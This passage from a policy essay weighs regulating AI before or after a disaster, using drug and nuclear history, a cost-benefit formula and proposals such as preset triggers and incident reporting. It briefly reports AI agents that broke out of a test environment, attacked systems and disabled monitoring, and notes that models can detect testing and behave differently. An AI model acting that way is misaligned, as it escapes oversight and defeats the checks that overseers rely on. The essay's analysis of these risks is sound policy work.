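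Casper and colleagues criticize people who respond to this dilemma by demanding more evidence before any regulation, though they do not dispute the dilemma itself. They argue that evidence is missing partly because no rule requires companies to produce it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down hazards, because the documents can be used against them in a lawsuit. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research in order to delay regulation.

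The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI (for example, by banning a certain use), and process rules, which govern how they work (for example, by making them register a model or report an incident). Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule will help reduce that ignorance. The paper lists 15 such process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

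This seems right, and California and New York have since adopted some of the measures. But Casper and colleagues defend process rules partly because they are cheap, which leaves open whether to impose large costs before a disaster. Passing a cheap rule does not ensure that an expensive one will follow. After the right-to-know law of 1986, chemical companies had no new federal engineering duties until 1992, and by then more American workers had died. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so people can agree about the dilemma and still disagree about what to do.

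### If the first disaster is too large or too late

Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people but left Congress, the FDA and the drug industry intact, so they could learn from it. Wiener argues that some rare catastrophes may not allow this. If an AI system escaped human control and could not be stopped, there might be nobody able to write a better rule.

A smaller disaster could also come too late. By then, hospitals and businesses may depend on the AI system so heavily that switching it off would do serious harm. Japan faced high costs when it shut down the reactors it relied on for electricity. And a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

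Some people think legislators will impose costly safety rules without waiting for a disaster, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this, since leaders who understood the danger before Hiroshima responded by building the bomb faster.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to produce an effective response. The table applies these conditions to an event that led to a strong law within eight months and to the July 2026 break-in.

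| Condition | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event is plausible enough to expect | Yes, other new drugs had already killed people | Yes, researchers had recorded dozens of smaller cases |
| Timely: there is still time to prevent something worse | Yes | Probably, but nobody knows how much |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Yes, about a hundred people died in pain | Weakly, since nobody was hurt |
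| Sudden: the harm comes all at once | Yes, within weeks | Mostly, though warning signs went back to May |
| Unexpected: it changes people's beliefs | For the public, but the solvent's toxicity was on record | For the public, less so for researchers |
| Attributed: people blame the right technology | Yes, one company's product | Yes, OpenAI confirmed its role |
| Backlash: people want restraint | Yes, against untested drugs | Some, including bills and a lawsuit |
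| Response ready: a workable proposal exists | Only partly, since the key section was missing | Yes, though the proposals conflict |

The clearest difference between the break-in and the Elixir disaster is that the break-in killed no one. It met most of the other conditions, and legislators had more of their AI proposals ready than Congress had of its drug proposals in 1937. The Elixir case also suggests that a proposal need not be complete beforehand if the remedy is simple. Congress has had less time to respond to the break-in than it took to pass the drug law, so the comparison could look different in a year.

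Deaths alone would not be enough to trigger costly safety mandates. If someone used AI to create a pandemic, the harm would be obvious but its connection to AI might not be. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and an attacker could divide the work among several accounts and models so that no company saw all of it. AI would probably also help develop the vaccine, which could make people want more AI. An attack on the electricity supply could likewise lead governments to spend more on AI for defense.

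Like Kingdon's policy streams, these conditions work better as a checklist than as a forecast. They are loose enough that, after the fact, we can nearly always find one that wasn't met. They also set out what it would take to get a response strong enough to prevent a catastrophe from AI far more capable than people. An event could fall short of that and still lead to a useful safety mandate.

### How a disaster can teach the wrong lesson

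Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to relying on warning shots at all. They think hoping for a disaster is callous, and they doubt that one would help. If an AI system running intensive care equipment let patients die in several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have accepted another explanation or lost interest. The campaigners conclude that a disaster persuades only people who already have some idea of what it would mean, so explaining the danger has to come first.

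The drug cases support them. Many of the mothers who had taken thalidomide did not mention it until Widukind Lenz asked about it by name. Walter Campbell of the FDA had to persuade Congress that the Elixir deaths were more than one company's mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and AI companies could blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a bioweapon, for example, a company might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

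Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. Chernobyl is another example, since American regulators treated it as a problem with Soviet reactors. Mass shootings have even led Republican state legislatures to loosen gun laws.

They also doubt that AI companies can learn from a failure as NASA learned from the Apollo 1 fire, because engineers cannot trace what went wrong inside a model. The July break-in only partly supports this. METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and learned a good deal about why they attacked. It identified an unsolvable test and weak isolation, which OpenAI can fix. But nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it would not do something similar.

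Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor disaster could help if politicians were ready to use it. They cite the aftermath of September 11, when American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. A ban on superhuman AI after an accident with a much weaker system could also be poorly matched to the event that prompted it. Opponents would argue that it was, as the chemical industry did about new safety rules when investigators concluded that someone had started the fire in West, Texas.

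### A worked calculation

A simple comparison helps to show what people disagree about. Suppose a government can impose a mandate now or wait five years and then decide. It should act now if

p × L × r > C + V

where:

- p is the probability of a disaster during the five years.
- L is the loss if it happens.
- r is the share of the risk that the mandate would remove.
- C is what the mandate would cost over the five years, including delayed benefits.
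- V is the value of what the government would learn by waiting, beyond what it would learn with the mandate in place.

These numbers are made up to illustrate the method. Let p be 5 percent and L be $1 trillion, the value American agencies would put on 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. Let the mandate remove 30 percent of the risk and cost $10 billion. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that waiting would reveal an equally good rule costing $10 billion less, and that companies could not switch to it after complying with the first. V is then 0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion.

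The expected benefit of acting is 0.05 × $1 trillion × 0.3 = $15 billion. This is slightly more than C + V, which is $13 billion, so the government should act. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Term | Starting value | Waiting becomes better if it is | Another possible value | Benefit against C + V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5% | Below 4.3% | 1% | $3 billion against $13 billion: wait |
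| L | $1 trillion | Below $867 billion | $10 trillion | $150 billion against $13 billion: act |
| r | 30% | Below 26% | 10% | $5 billion against $13 billion: wait |
| C | $10 billion | Above $12 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion against $53 billion: wait |
| V | $3 billion | Above $5 billion | −$2 billion | $15 billion against $8 billion: act |

Some mandates produce evidence that waiting would not, so V can be negative. Casper and colleagues argue for process rules on the same grounds. But V can be positive for a rule that blocks research, such as the early DNA guidelines, which restricted experiments that would have measured the risk.

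Reasonable people could disagree about p, L or C by a factor of ten or more, so the formula cannot establish whether the mandate is justified. The formula is also nearly useless for extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, L is $80 quadrillion, and a probability of one in 1.8 million would justify this mandate. The same calculation would justify almost any other mandate, including one that conflicts with it. And r might even be negative if a rule slowed the more careful developers and let a careless one take the lead.

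Delayed benefits can have an equally large effect in the other direction. Mulligan estimated that a six-month delay to the COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States about $470 billion. With r at 30 percent, an AI mandate that delayed just one equally valuable advance by six months would not be justified even if a $1 trillion disaster were certain.

People who argue about waiting tend to focus on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, but governments have more control over the other three terms. They can raise r by aiming a rule at an observed failure, lower C by allowing cheaper ways to comply, and lower V by making the rule easy to correct.

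### How to act without a disaster

The easiest way to prepare is to draft a bill in advance. Congress and regulators have generally moved faster when they already had a proposal or the legal power to act, but the proposal has often addressed a different problem from the one behind the disaster. Legislators could make this mismatch less likely by drafting separate provisions for different failures, such as stolen models, agents that escape from tests, and AI help with weapons. They could also let an agency order precautions once it makes certain findings, so that Congress does not have to pass a new law for each fix. The NRC and the Interior Department both used existing powers this way.

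A preset trigger commits someone in advance to taking a precaution if certain evidence appears. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many contain "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to a model if tests show that it can help people make biological weapons. The company then avoids most of the expense unless the danger appears, which lowers the expected value of C.

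Such a commitment is weak if the company can waive it. In 1985 the space shuttle flew six times despite a formal reason not to launch. Waiving a legal trigger should therefore require an outsider's approval, as it does in the Navy's submarine program. The trigger should not depend on test scores alone, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. An unauthorized escape from a test environment would be a harder trigger to dispute. The rule should also specify what a company must show before it resumes work. Japan failed to settle this for its reactors before they stopped.

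Investigating near misses provides some of the lessons of a disaster without the deaths. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, so legislators could start by removing that condition. Investigators also need a legal right to a company's records, because without one they may see only what the company agrees to show them, as METR did with OpenAI.

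However, an honest report can become evidence in court. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and other developers may decide to disclose less. Aviation partly addresses this problem: the FAA is lenient toward pilots who report their own mistakes, and federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages. A similar rule for AI could protect the report while leaving the company liable for what it did.

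Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk even in years without an accident. If insurers thought a company had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, they would charge at least $100 million a year, though perhaps less if the company took precautions they trusted. But insurers have almost no record of large AI accidents to work from. Bengio and colleagues add that courts may struggle to decide who is responsible when a developer, another company's application and a user all contribute to the harm. Insurance also cannot cover a loss that would bankrupt the insurer. The 1957 law that made American reactor owners carry insurance also limited what they would owe after an accident. Insurance therefore suits moderate accidents much better than catastrophes.

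Finally, a review date makes an early mistake easier to correct, which lowers V. The NIH's first DNA guidelines had no procedure for changing them. But a mandate should stay in force after its review date until someone decides to change it, or it could lapse by default, as much of the main American pandemic preparedness law did in 2023. The law should also state in advance what evidence would justify tightening or relaxing the mandate. Otherwise companies may put off complying because they expect each new administration to reverse the rule, as chemical companies had reason to do with the safer-technology rule.
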